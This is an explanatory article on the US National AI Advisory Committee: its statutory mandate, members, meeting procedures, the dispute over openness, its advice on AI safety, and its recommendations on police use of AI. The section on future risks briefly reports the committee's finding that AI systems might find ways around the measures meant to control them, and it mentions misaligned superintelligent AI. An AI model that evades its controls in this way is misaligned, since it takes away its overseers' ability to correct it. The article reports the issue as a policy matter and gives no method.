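# Public meetings of the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 onward

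## What is the committee, and how do its public meetings work?

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the President of the United States on artificial intelligence. Congress called for it in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act, which passed as part of the defense bill for 2021. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement and technical standards, runs its meetings. The committee first met on 4 May 2022, and its last known meeting was on 28 January 2025. In between, its members heard dozens of outside speakers and voted, in public and by name, on nonbinding advice about AI safety, police use of AI, jobs and other topics.

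### What the law requires

Under section 5104, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Secretary of Commerce is responsible for setting up the committee and appointing its members. Members are to come from universities, companies, federal laboratories and nonprofits, including civil rights and disability rights groups. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal work on AI.

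The section lists thirteen subjects for that advice. About half concern the National AI Initiative, the federal program of AI research and training under the same law, including whether it meets its goals, how it divides its money, and whether it needs updating. The others include American competitiveness, the effects of AI on workers, cooperation with allies, and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. Another is the state of the science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence", a phrase critics later held the committee to. Section 5104 does not define artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

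The chair must also establish a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. The committee must submit a report to the President and ten committees of Congress within a year of 1 January 2021, and then at least once every three years. The committee still had no members when the first deadline passed, and it published its first report in May 2023.

NIST set out the committee's working rules in its *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The committee must have at least nine members, who serve three-year terms without pay, and it must meet at least twice a year. It sends its reports to the President and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce. The Law Enforcement Subcommittee advises the President through the full committee, so the full committee votes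 on the subcommittee's papers.

### The first 27 members

The Commerce Department announced the first members on 14 April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists twelve people from companies, seven from universities and eight from nonprofits, labor and trade bodies. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic. One of the last eight, Victoria Espinel, ran BSA, the software industry's trade association, so industry had slightly more than twelve members. Nobody on the list worked for a federal laboratory or a disability rights organization, though the statute names both.

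Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, became chair, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, became vice chair. At the first meeting, Vogel announced five working groups, on trustworthy AI, research, the workforce, competitiveness and international cooperation. MeriTalk reported that each member would serve on two of them. The committee reorganized the groups in its second year, but working groups have done most of the drafting throughout.

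### A meeting from notice to minutes

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs the committee's meetings. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), an advisory committee must open its meetings to the public and give timely notice of them in the Federal Register. Interested people may attend, speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. The committee must keep detailed minutes, which its chair must certify.

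The Federal Register announces meetings in advance. Its notice for the meeting of 12 December 2024, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2024), appeared 17 days ahead and gave the time, the purpose and a deadline for written comments, which was two days before the meeting. NIST treats every emailed comment as a public document. For the meeting of 2 May 2024, the Federal Register notice set aside about ten minutes for public speakers, first come, first served, and warned that they might get two minutes each, enough for about five people. Most of the meetings were virtual. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that this format can exclude people without internet access or suitable equipment.

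NIST then posts an agenda, sometimes with the drafts attached. The NAIAC (2024) agenda for 2 May linked to draft papers on AI safety, data transparency and privacy, so anyone could read them before the members' debate.

NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record a full-day meeting on 22 February 2024. A NIST official opened it at 9:04 a.m. and confirmed that it fell under FACA. The working groups reported on what they were drafting. Members of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee then presented four papers. The full committee questioned them and asked for changes, and Vogel called a vote on each paper.

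If a quorum is present, members vote by roll call, and a paper passes with a majority. In practice, members chose between "approve", "approve with edits" and "recuse". On the first paper, one member approved, 18 approved with edits and five were absent. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused on the second, which dealt with the reporting of commercial AI products; no reason is recorded in the minutes. Nobody voted against any of the four papers. Most votes that day were to approve with edits, so the text the members voted on was not yet final.

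After the votes, thirteen invited speakers sat on three panels about AI in science, data transparency, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Members questioned each panel and then discussed among themselves what they had heard. At the end, Vogel read out public comments from the online chat and invited people in the room to speak. One participant asked how to attract AI workers from Latin America who were moving to China. Three organizations had also sent letters. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, wrote several pages on job loss, workplace surveillance and retraining, and a research team wrote about speech recognition that fails people who stutter. Each letter got one sentence in the minutes. The meeting closed at 3:38 p.m.

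Some meetings have no votes. At a listening session on 10 July 2024, six members spent about 85 minutes with five speakers from civil rights and disability groups, according to NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024). The speakers' requests included support for outside auditors of AI products and, until regulations are ready, "buyer beware" warnings about the potential harms of AI-powered technologies. The members' questions included when an agency should be allowed to waive the government's minimum safeguards. Two members of the public emailed remarks during the session, and NIST attached these to the minutes without a reply.

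Video of the meetings tends to appear online before the minutes. A saved copy of the committee's old ai.gov page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*, dates from October 2024 or later. It links to NIST's video gallery for the meetings of 22 July, 1 August and 4 September, but lists their summaries as "coming soon".

### Recommendations and "non-decisional" documents

The same page sorts the committee's papers into two lists. One holds recommendations for government action. For example, NAIAC's *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023) calls on every federal agency to prioritize AI purchasing and include it in its plans for the next presidential transition. The other holds findings, statements, explainers and records of panels, which the committee calls non-decisional documents.

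The label "non-decisional" can mislead, because members do vote on some of the papers listed under it. One is a roadmap for the Law Enforcement Subcommittee, the first such paper they approved in February 2024. The list also includes the committee's first annual report, which proposes 24 actions for the White House. When a paper contains both recommendations and findings, the committee may vote on them separately. On 22 July 2024 it passed the recommendations in a paper on testing police AI, and the NAIAC (2024) agenda for 4 September listed a separate vote on the findings.

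### Chronology

The ai.gov page lists 22 numbered meetings up to September 2024, and later meetings have no number. The Law Enforcement Subcommittee held meetings 13 and 16. The NAIAC (2024) minutes of 5 April show that only the subcommittee's members voted at meeting 16.

| No. | Date | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May 2022 | First meeting; working groups set up |
| 2 | 12–13 October 2022 | Field hearing at Stanford University |
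| 3 | 10 February 2023 | Field hearing at SAS Institute |
| 4 | 25 April 2023 | Discussion of the first annual report |
| 5 | 20, 22 and 27 June 2023 | Panels of civil rights groups, AI community groups and unions |
| 6 | 19 July 2023 | Committee business |
| 7 | 3 August 2023 | Panels on AI's benefits and open-source models |
| 8 | 12 September 2023 | Committee business |
| 9 | 29 September 2023 | Panels on social benefits and copyright |
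| 10–12 | 19 October, 15 November and 13 December 2023 | Committee business |
| 13 | 19 January 2024 | Law Enforcement Subcommittee |
| 14 | 22 February 2024 | Votes and three panels |
| 15 | 5 March 2024 | Two panels on AI safety |
| 16 | 5 April 2024 | Law Enforcement Subcommittee |
| 17 | 16 April 2024 | Panels on workers and on science |
| 18 | 2 May 2024 | Debate on draft papers |
| 19 | 9–11 July 2024 | Three days, including listening sessions |
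| 20 | 22 July 2024 | Vote on testing police AI |
| 21 | 1 August 2024 | Virtual briefing and meeting |
| 22 | 4 September 2024 | Vote on findings; panel on workers |
| – | 10 October 2024 | University of California, San Diego; draft Transition Report |
| – | 21 November 2024 | Briefings on AI hardware and energy (announced) |
| – | 12 December 2024 | Draft report for the new administration (probably held) |
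| – | 28 January 2025 | Vote on the report to President Trump |

The evidence for the later meetings is uneven. NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) gives the plan for San Diego, and NIST dates two sets of panel proceedings to that month. The evidence for the November briefings is the Federal Register notice. The evidence that the December meeting took place is indirect. NIST revised NAIAC's *DRAFT Agenda* (2024) on 13 December, the day after the scheduled meeting, and the agenda states that a video link "was sent" to people who had registered. It would be odd to update the agenda this way for a cancelled meeting, but this is weaker evidence than minutes would be.

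The January 2025 meeting is well documented. The Federal Register announced it, NAIAC's *DRAFT Agenda* (2025) scheduled a vote, and FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reported the result. NIST also has a video page for the meeting, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Meeting* (2025).

A one-page NAIAC sheet from May 2024 gives a higher count of 26 public sessions, with more than 70 experts, when the numbered meetings had reached only 17 or 18. The sheet seems to count each panel as a session. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) does this in a table that lists the single meeting of 22 February three times. The table has 22 entries for June 2023 to April 2024, with 77 speakers in total, and the four meetings before June 2023 bring the number of sessions to 26. The sheet does not explain its total, but this explanation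 fits best.

### The dispute over openness

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit that supported the committee's mission, accused the committee in its first year of violating the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). By CAIDP's count, the public asked more than 20 questions at one open meeting and the committee answered none. As of 13 October 2022, the last day of the second meeting, CAIDP could not find the public's comments or the meeting records on the committee's website.

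It also objected to NIST's plan, announced in July 2022, to contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses without competitive bidding. The institute would do research for the committee, attend its meetings and draft its reports for the members to review and approve.

CAIDP raised all this in a letter dated 28 October 2022. It asked the committee to post every document prepared for its members, give the public a meaningful part in the work, and set up the Law Enforcement Subcommittee. It also wanted the committee either to justify using the contractor or to have its members write a report themselves. It requested a reply by 11 November.

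Some of this later happened. The committee posted the four comments from the October meeting, two of which came from CAIDP's own people. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* page, which dates from March 2023, now also includes the questions from May 2022 and another CAIDP letter. The subcommittee started work in August 2023. CAIDP's account contains no justification for the contractor. After the February 2023 meeting, CAIDP again alleged a violation because the committee had published only the agenda.

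It is unclear how much of this was unlawful. FACA requires a committee to keep its papers open to inspection at one office, but CAIDP's complaint was mostly about a website. The act lets people speak or file statements but does not require the committee to answer them. The contract left approval with the members. Still, the complaint fairly describes how hard it was to follow the committee in 2022. Five months after the first meeting, an outsider could not read online what the public had asked there.

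Some members also called for "much more public engagement and public deliberation" in Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, an excerpt from the first annual report. In its second year, the committee held sessions nearly every month, starting with one in June 2023 that had 27 speakers. Written comments stayed rare. NIST's page shows none for three of the first ten meetings, and the two for August 2023 came from invited speakers.

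### Where the records are now

The old ai.gov page is gone. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, and NIST provides the list of members only on request. The page links to NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an index of 19 recommendations and 14 non-decisional documents, nearly all of which are linked as Internet Archive Wayback Machine copies from 21 January 2025. Anyone who wants agendas or minutes has to email NIST, although several agendas from late 2024 and January 2025 are still on its site. The ACLU of Massachusetts keeps a copy of the old ai.gov page and some of the papers.

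NIST's video gallery is the place to start for recordings. The Year-Two report also links to individual sessions through April 2024, some on outside video hosts. One paper, the October 2024 proceedings on AI and "just transitions" for American workers, is missing. NIST's index offers it by email, but the address listed contains a typo.

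## What did the committee advise on trustworthy AI and AI safety?

On 25 April 2023 the committee met at the Commerce Department to discuss a draft of its first annual report. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, and NIST's director said in her prepared remarks that generative AI was in the news every day. But much of the draft dealt with who in the government should be in charge of AI, and what staff and money they should have.

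### The Year One report

The final version, NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), came out in May. It has four themes, with 14 objectives and 24 actions.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in trustworthy AI | Put trustworthy AI governance into practice; strengthen AI leadership and funding in the White House; strengthen AI leadership in the agencies; help small and medium-sized organizations; make sure AI is lawful and expands opportunity | 10 |
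| Leadership in research and development | Support research on AI systems in their social setting; set up an observatory to measure AI progress; build a national research resource | 3 |
| Supporting the workforce | Modernize labor market data; build a federal workforce that can use AI | 6 |
| International cooperation | Deepen alliances on AI; form a coalition on AI for climate work; expand AI diplomacy; expand joint research | 5 |

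The committee took its definition of "trustworthy" from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023 on Congress's instructions. Trustworthy AI in this sense is reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair. The framework helps organizations find and reduce the risks of an AI system at every stage, from design to use.

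The committee wanted the President to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report within a year on what they had learned. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), or another suitable body, would then review the results and look for ways to expand the framework's use. To encourage companies to use it, the committee suggested that OMB could guide agencies to make sure their contractors had adopted the framework or something like it, and that the government could attach conditions to federal funding.

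The committee also recommended filling empty posts. The White House's National AI Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022, and the post of US Chief Technology Officer had been vacant throughout Biden's presidency. For most of its existence, the initiative office had three full-time staff on loan from elsewhere, and the committee wanted at least six permanent ones.

The members also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would push agencies to apply the principles of trustworthy AI. An Emerging Technology Council, perhaps led by the Vice President, would coordinate technology policy and treat civil rights, the economy and national security as equal concerns. The members pointed out that Congress had authorized over $1 billion for AI work at NIST and other agencies in fiscal year 2021 but had not provided all of it.

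Seven of the ten actions on trustworthy AI concern posts, coordination or funding, and none sets a new rule for what companies may build or sell. Four members discussed the draft at a public event the next day, and the transcript, Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023), helps explain why the actions took this form. Vogel, the chair, described "a strict reading" of the mandate, under which the committee advises the President and the White House. Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS said the proposals on workers offered "tactical things that government can do".

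Alexandra Givens (2023) of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the idea that the government should lead by example. She urged the committee to keep pressing for staff, resources and coordination.

### The dissent

Four members thought tactical advice was not enough. They were Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan of the AI company Vera, the law professor Frank Pasquale, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions. The Year One report includes their joint statement, which Data & Society also published. They were pleased with many of the recommendations and objected mainly to the report's foundation.

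The four had wanted to build the committee's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document from October 2022. The Leadership Conference (2023), a coalition of civil rights groups, had asked in February that the committee's work complement both the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The majority used the Blueprint to some extent. The "core beliefs" in the report's introduction follow its five principles almost in order: safe systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice, and a human to turn to. The four called this use of the Blueprint "insufficient".

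They argued that policy needs a stable base of values because technology keeps changing. They also argued that AI companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent that the government should expressly put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. They said executive orders could not do this alone and wanted Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy. They also wanted audits in the public interest, with some means of redress for people harmed by AI, and new protections for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, fire and monitor them.

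The two approaches can lead to different decisions. An agency that manages risk decides how much risk to accept in return for a system's benefits, while an agency that starts from rights may have to rule out a system however useful it is.

In June 2023 the committee reorganized itself into nine working groups, which are listed in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. The group on "Rights-Respecting AI" had the same four people as members, which gave them a chance to develop the idea. Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) drafted a proposal in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, and the committee discussed it on 12 September. A month later the full committee issued its own version.

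NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) combines risk management with the protection of rights. Agencies would still manage risk under the NIST framework, but they would have to set their risk tolerance at a level that protects civil rights. The committee also advised each agency to define algorithmic discrimination in its own field. Agencies that enforce civil rights laws should have the technical skill to investigate it, perhaps through a special office like the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology.

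This addressed the dissenters' main point about as well as a paper on a voluntary framework could, but the wording is soft in places. For example, agencies "may elect to not use AI at all" if even the best available technology is too risky. The committee also left out the privacy law, the public-interest audits and the new protections for workers.

### Existential risk and artificial general intelligence

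Also in October 2023, the committee issued a two-sentence statement, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). Existential risk usually means the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The members wrote that arguments about it "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or distract from AI's opportunities. They took no position on whether the danger is real. Someone worried about existential risk would want evidence that attention to it had taken anything away from work on existing harms, and the members gave none.

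NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a set of findings from the same month, discusses the dangers at more length. It grew out of a hearing on 3 August 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned of catastrophe, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The findings cover misuse, unintended harm, job losses and inequality, and catastrophic risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. They include the possibility that AI systems will find ways around the measures meant to control them. The members noted that experts disagree about which of these risks are existential and how likely they are.

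Some of the committee's sourcing is poor. For the claim about AI evading control, it cited a news story about researchers who had broken chatbots' safeguards, which is a different problem. For the concern that AI could act unpredictably, it cited a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics.

The findings also list remedies experts had suggested, including licenses for certain AI systems, "kill switches" for rogue AI, and secret research on how to respond if people lose control of an AI system. The committee did not recommend these remedies itself.

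Thomas Larsen, director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risk, wrote to the committee on 18 October 2023, the day before it met. NIST lists no other comments for that meeting. Larsen saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years. He asked for a registry of advanced AI chips and a federal office that would license the most advanced models before companies could develop or deploy them. The office could also pause a dangerous project in an emergency.

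The group published the letter in November as Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023). It added an introduction, in which it correctly noted that the committee's charter repeats the law's call for advice on artificial general intelligence. The October findings do not use the term. Their closest reference is to "superintelligent AI acting in ways misaligned with human values", in a list of long-term risks. But the law asks for advice on the state of the science, which the committee could have given without agreeing to any of Larsen's proposals.

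The October papers are dated only by month. The committee met once that month, on the 19th, so the members probably approved the papers then. No minutes seem to be online, but NAIAC's Year-Two report links to a recording of the meeting.

### Reporting harms, and the AI Safety Institute

In an October paper, the committee proposed a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, to monitor AI risks and work with companies and universities. In November it recommended a trial system through which developers, companies that use AI and ordinary users could report "adverse events", meaning harm that an AI system had caused after its release. The committee argued that nobody understood the risks of advanced models well enough to regulate them properly, and that such reports would help.

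NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to develop ways of testing AI. A month later, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) advised the government on how to make the institute work. Most of the advice was about money. The institute was gathering a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits, and the committee warned against leaving sensitive or critical research to these volunteers. It said the institute needed its own full-time researchers and computing power. The committee named no sum but pointed out that Britain had put an initial £100 million into its own institute. It also suggested tasks for the US institute, including developing standards for labeling AI-generated content, an auditing framework, and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

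In its Year-Two report, NAIAC wrote that the White House had "now" implemented this recommendation, which it summarized as a call to set up an institute inside NIST. This gets the order of events wrong, because the institute already existed when the committee wrote its advice. NAIAC also did not mention in this note whether the institute got the money.

### The safety panels of March 2024

On 5 March 2024 the committee spent nearly all of a three-hour virtual meeting on what "AI safety" means and how to achieve it. The NAIAC (2024) agenda lists fifteen speakers on two panels, which left each about ten minutes, including questions. Haven moderated the panel on what safety should cover, and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell the one on methods.

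The result was NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which the committee approved in May. Haven and O'Sullivan helped write it, along with members from Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) for 2 May lists it last of nine items in a session of about two and a half hours. The footnotes in *AI Safety* credit specific claims to the speakers who made them, so readers can see whose views the committee adopted.

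The paper's first finding is that AI safety has both technical and "sociotechnical" sides. Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School defined a sociotechnical system as a technology together with the organizations and society around it. Kroll and Deborah Raji, a fellow at Mozilla, cited the 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as failures of organizations as well as machines. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon warned that people may trust an algorithm too much to notice its mistakes. He also gave examples of harm from AI that works as designed, such as criminals using a language model to write phishing messages. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued for this reason that nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone.

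The committee concluded that AI safety covers both simple and advanced systems, and both present and future harms. The speakers it credited for this conclusion included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, and Angela Jiang of OpenAI.

In its second finding, the committee called for more empirical research. William Isaac of Google DeepMind described the evidence behind current evaluations as underdeveloped. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington said that alignment, which means making a system behave as its designers intend, had proved hard to measure. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon, who also spoke, wrote in a paper with colleagues that red-teaming had no agreed best practices. The committee also cited an estimate that safety makes up only 2% of AI research.

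In the same finding the committee judged that the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks was, "for now, largely speculative", a view it credited to two of the fifteen speakers, Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. This is a stronger claim than the October findings, which had reported disagreement among experts. But it is weaker than it sounds, because direct evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened is bound to be scarce, as the committee had more or less said in October, and the members used the point to argue for more research. The judgment also dates from early 2024, before AI agents that work alone on long tasks came into wide use, so it should not be taken as a description of the evidence today.

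The third finding is that safety work needs a wide range of methods. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Tamara Kneese of Data & Society and Meserole all thought that technical fixes alone would probably fall short. The committee drew on evidence from Isaac and from a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which found that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system can do. The rest looked at how people interact with it or at its effects on society. This count doesn't measure how much harm each kind of test prevents, so it can't show how much effort each deserves. The speakers disagreed about companies' own testing. Julia Angwin, a journalist who founded Proof News, had found little evidence that companies check their models for harm to society, but the committee noted that Jiang's testimony suggested otherwise.

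The paper recommended that the AI Safety Institute treat safety as a broad field and write standards for all of it, from biased decisions by simple software to the dangers of the most advanced models. It also recommended that the government put "substantial funding" into research on measuring AI risks, especially sociotechnical testing, which the committee thought the most neglected. The committee again named no sum. The paper does not mention artificial general intelligence.

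The institute started with a narrower focus. In slides from 11 June 2024 (NIST, 2024), the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a plan to test the most advanced models directly, focusing at first on abilities that could threaten national security. A new office with few staff has good reason to start with the most dangerous abilities, but the committee had warned a month earlier against this kind of emphasis on one type of risk. In June 2025 the Trump administration restructured the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name.

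### Did Biden's executive order follow the advice?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the Year One report. The committee claimed some of the credit in November, when NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023) said that the order "adopts major recommendations" from the report. NAIAC's *Impact*, a one-page sheet from May 2024, lists eight measures in the order as committee recommendations put into practice. The Year-Two report sets the committee's advice beside passages from the order, so readers can check the claim.

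| What the committee had asked for | What the order did, in the passages that the committee cited | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A senior official in charge of AI at each agency | Required a Chief AI Officer at each agency | Close |
| A council on emerging technology, perhaps led by the Vice President | Set up a White House council on AI | Partial |
| A trial of the NIST framework in at least three agencies, with reports within a year | Called on several agencies to adopt the framework | Partial: wider, but no trial or reports |
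| A national research resource for AI | Launched a pilot | Close |
| Fewer barriers to foreign AI talent, including visa caps and green card backlogs | Told the Homeland Security Department to review and modernize some immigration routes | Partial |
| An international coalition on AI for climate work | Told the Energy Department to seek partners for AI models in science, energy and security | Loose |

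The order contained versions of several of the committee's ideas, but it is harder to tell whether the committee was the reason they were included. The case for its influence is strongest for the Chief AI Officers. The Year One report had pointed out that no law or order required an agency to name a senior official to lead its AI work, and the order then required agencies to do so. For the research resource, the order credits a different body, a task force whose plan the committee had endorsed. NAIAC itself cited four earlier proposals for something similar to the council. White House staff had also briefed the committee's working groups while the groups were preparing the report, and may have given the members some of these ideas.

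The Year-Two list has a ninth entry that is missing from the one-page sheet. In that entry, NAIAC matched the order's language on civil rights and workers with the statement by Haven, O'Sullivan, Pasquale and Ballantyne. The committee thus counted among its successes a position it had declined to adopt in the Year One report.

The committee claimed no success on several of its Year One proposals, including those on the vacant White House posts, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, and more money for the initiative office, NIST's AI work and civil rights enforcement. An executive order could not have provided this money, because only Congress can appropriate funds.

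## What did it recommend on police use of AI?

The National AI Initiative Act required the Law Enforcement Subcommittee to advise on bias, data security, how agencies should adopt AI, and legal standards. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024) dates the subcommittee's creation to the summer of 2023, more than a year after the main committee first met.

Its papers list ten members. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, was the chair. Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief in Miami, was the only police officer. Anthony Bak was head of AI at Palantir, and Benji Hutchinson was chief revenue officer of Rank One Computing, which makes facial recognition software. Esha Bhandari came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO also sat on the main committee. The other four were Rashawn Ray of the AIR Equity Initiative and three professors,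 one each in law, psychology and computer science.

### The roadmap

The roadmap was the subcommittee's first paper. It covers immigration enforcement, bail, prisons and parole as well as criminal investigations. It lists 14 legal and ethical issues, although the introduction gives the number as 13. The issues are grouped under three questions: whether a tool works, what it could do to civil liberties, and whether the public gets notice and a say.

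The members organized their work by what police want to do with AI, not by type of technology. Police can use facial recognition to name a suspect in a photo or to scan a crowd, and these uses may need different rules. The members also saw a risk in using AI too little. Strict limits could push officers back to interrogations and consent searches, which have civil liberties problems of their own. Some of the legal questions were new, such as whether a court can admit a recording of a suspect confessing to a friend's voice that police had cloned.

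When the full committee discussed the roadmap on 22 February 2024, its members asked for more guidance on how to judge whether a police department is ready for AI, and on how to tell when it no longer needs a surveillance tool. They then voted on the roadmap and three recommendations about transparency. NAIAC's minutes give these counts:

| Paper | Approve | Approve with edits | Recuse | Absent |
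|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | 1 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| "Common commercial products" exception | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| "Sensitive law enforcement" exception | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Public use policies | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 |

The last row adds up to 23 instead of 24 because the tally leaves out Christina Montgomery of IBM.

### Two gaps in the inventories

A 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish an AI use case inventory. The Federal Chief Information Officers Council, which writes guidance for the inventories, told agencies to leave out AI "embedded within common commercial products". It gave word processors and map navigation as examples but did not define the phrase.

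NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Common Commercial Products' Exception* (2024) recommended that the exception not cover any product, however common, that police use in ways that affect people's rights or safety. The subcommittee agreed that the public doesn't need to know that the FBI uses Microsoft Office. But facial recognition and license plate readers are also on sale to anyone, and an agency could build a model to predict crime in Excel.

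Some members asked why the subcommittee wanted to adjust the exception instead of writing a new rule. Farhang Heydari, the Vanderbilt law professor who presented the three recommendations, and his colleagues replied that they did not want to disrupt the inventory rules, which apply to every federal agency. Members also said that agencies might one day have to report too much as companies add AI to more of their products, but agreed that this was not yet a problem. The main edit changed the title to make clear that the aim was more reporting. The paper uses two Microsoft products as examples, which may be why Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself.

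The second exception, for "sensitive law enforcement" uses, had left more visible gaps in the inventories. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Sensitive Law Enforcement' Exception* (2024) reports that the Justice Department's 2022 inventory was one page long and listed a single FBI system, for sorting crime tips. The FBI had been using facial recognition for almost a decade, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found significant use of it at the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the federal firearms bureau. The department added a few uses in 2023 but still listed no facial recognition by these agencies.

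GAO also audited the inventories. It found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 agencies but concluded that the Justice Department had met every requirement, even though programs were missing from its inventory. When asked about this, GAO said the department had deemed those programs sensitive, a decision it could make without any outside check.

The committee proposed a strong presumption in favor of disclosure. An agency could withhold details if releasing them would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or put someone at risk, but it could not withhold the existence of a tool. It would have to document each decision to withhold and get its Chief AI Officer's approval.

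Reggie Townsend of SAS asked whether this would hurt investigations by revealing what federal police can do. The subcommittee's members answered that the inventories contain very little detail. According to the paper's footnotes, the FBI had already described its facial recognition system in a public privacy assessment, so it is hard to see what the FBI would protect by leaving it out of the inventory.

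The draft also called for "external review" of decisions to withhold, but members changed this to "oversight" to signal that the reviewers would be government officials. This weakened the proposal, since the problem was that the government had been checking itself. Liz O'Sullivan of Vera asked for regular audits of the inventories. The subcommittee's members suggested a joint recommendation covering all agencies, but no such paper appears in NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), the index of the committee's published work. Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University recused herself from this vote, and no reason was recorded.

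### Public use policies

The committee's third recommendation was about the rules officers follow when they use AI. In November 2023, OMB, the White House budget office, had published draft rules for federal AI. They required impact assessments, monitoring and training for AI that affects rights or safety, but did not explicitly require agencies to write down when their staff may use a tool.

NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommends requiring a public policy for each high-risk AI tool. The policy would state which crimes officers may use the tool to investigate, who may use it, what training and evidence they need first, and whether a supervisor or court must approve its use. It would also cover how long the agency keeps the data and who else may see it.

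David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, noticed a conflict with the previous recommendation. An agency that could keep a sensitive tool out of the inventory could hardly publish its policy for using that tool. The members settled on requiring a policy for every high-risk tool, but requiring agencies to publish it only if the tool belongs in the inventory. The fix is sensible, but an agency that stretches the "sensitive" exception can hide both the tool and its rules. Townsend said the three recommendations reinforced one another, and the committee agreed to think about how to get the government to adopt them all.

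O'Sullivan got the sections on data added. She also asked whether police should have to tell criminal defendants when AI had helped build the case against them. The subcommittee's members replied that use policies were meant to inform the general public, and said they might take up her question later.

### How often do police use a tool?

An inventory entry does not show how often police use a tool. FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?* traces the next recommendation partly to a visit to Miami, where subcommittee members asked how many times a year the police used facial recognition and were told "around 40." Bambauer thought the number was important context: "It's not like everyone's being tracked everywhere."

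The subcommittee approved the recommendation 6–0 on 5 April 2024, with Bhandari, Ray and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin absent. NAIAC's tally for that day does not include Ballantyne. Bhandari, the only member from a civil liberties group, is also missing from the attendance list for 22 February. The full committee considered the paper on 2 May and issued it that month.

NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) recommends that each law enforcement agency publish yearly figures on how many times it used a high-risk AI tool, for what purpose and at what cost, including any grants or donations. The agency would also report searches it ran for other agencies. For facial recognition, it would break the figures down by type of crime, source of the image and job of the person searching. For gunshot detectors, it would report where the sensors are, how many alerts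 they sent and how many cases followed.

Outsiders could use such figures to check whether an agency was following its use policy. If an agency promised to use facial recognition only for violent crime, but its figures included shoplifting cases, they would know it had broken that promise. Bak said that agencies' computer systems should be able to produce the figures easily. Hutchinson agreed that the task was not too complex, but expected trouble getting federal, state and local agencies to count in the same way. Both worked for technology companies, so they were well placed to judge the technical part. Outsiders could not learn from the figures how often a tool was wrong, because the committee did not ask agencies to count errors.

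### Field tests

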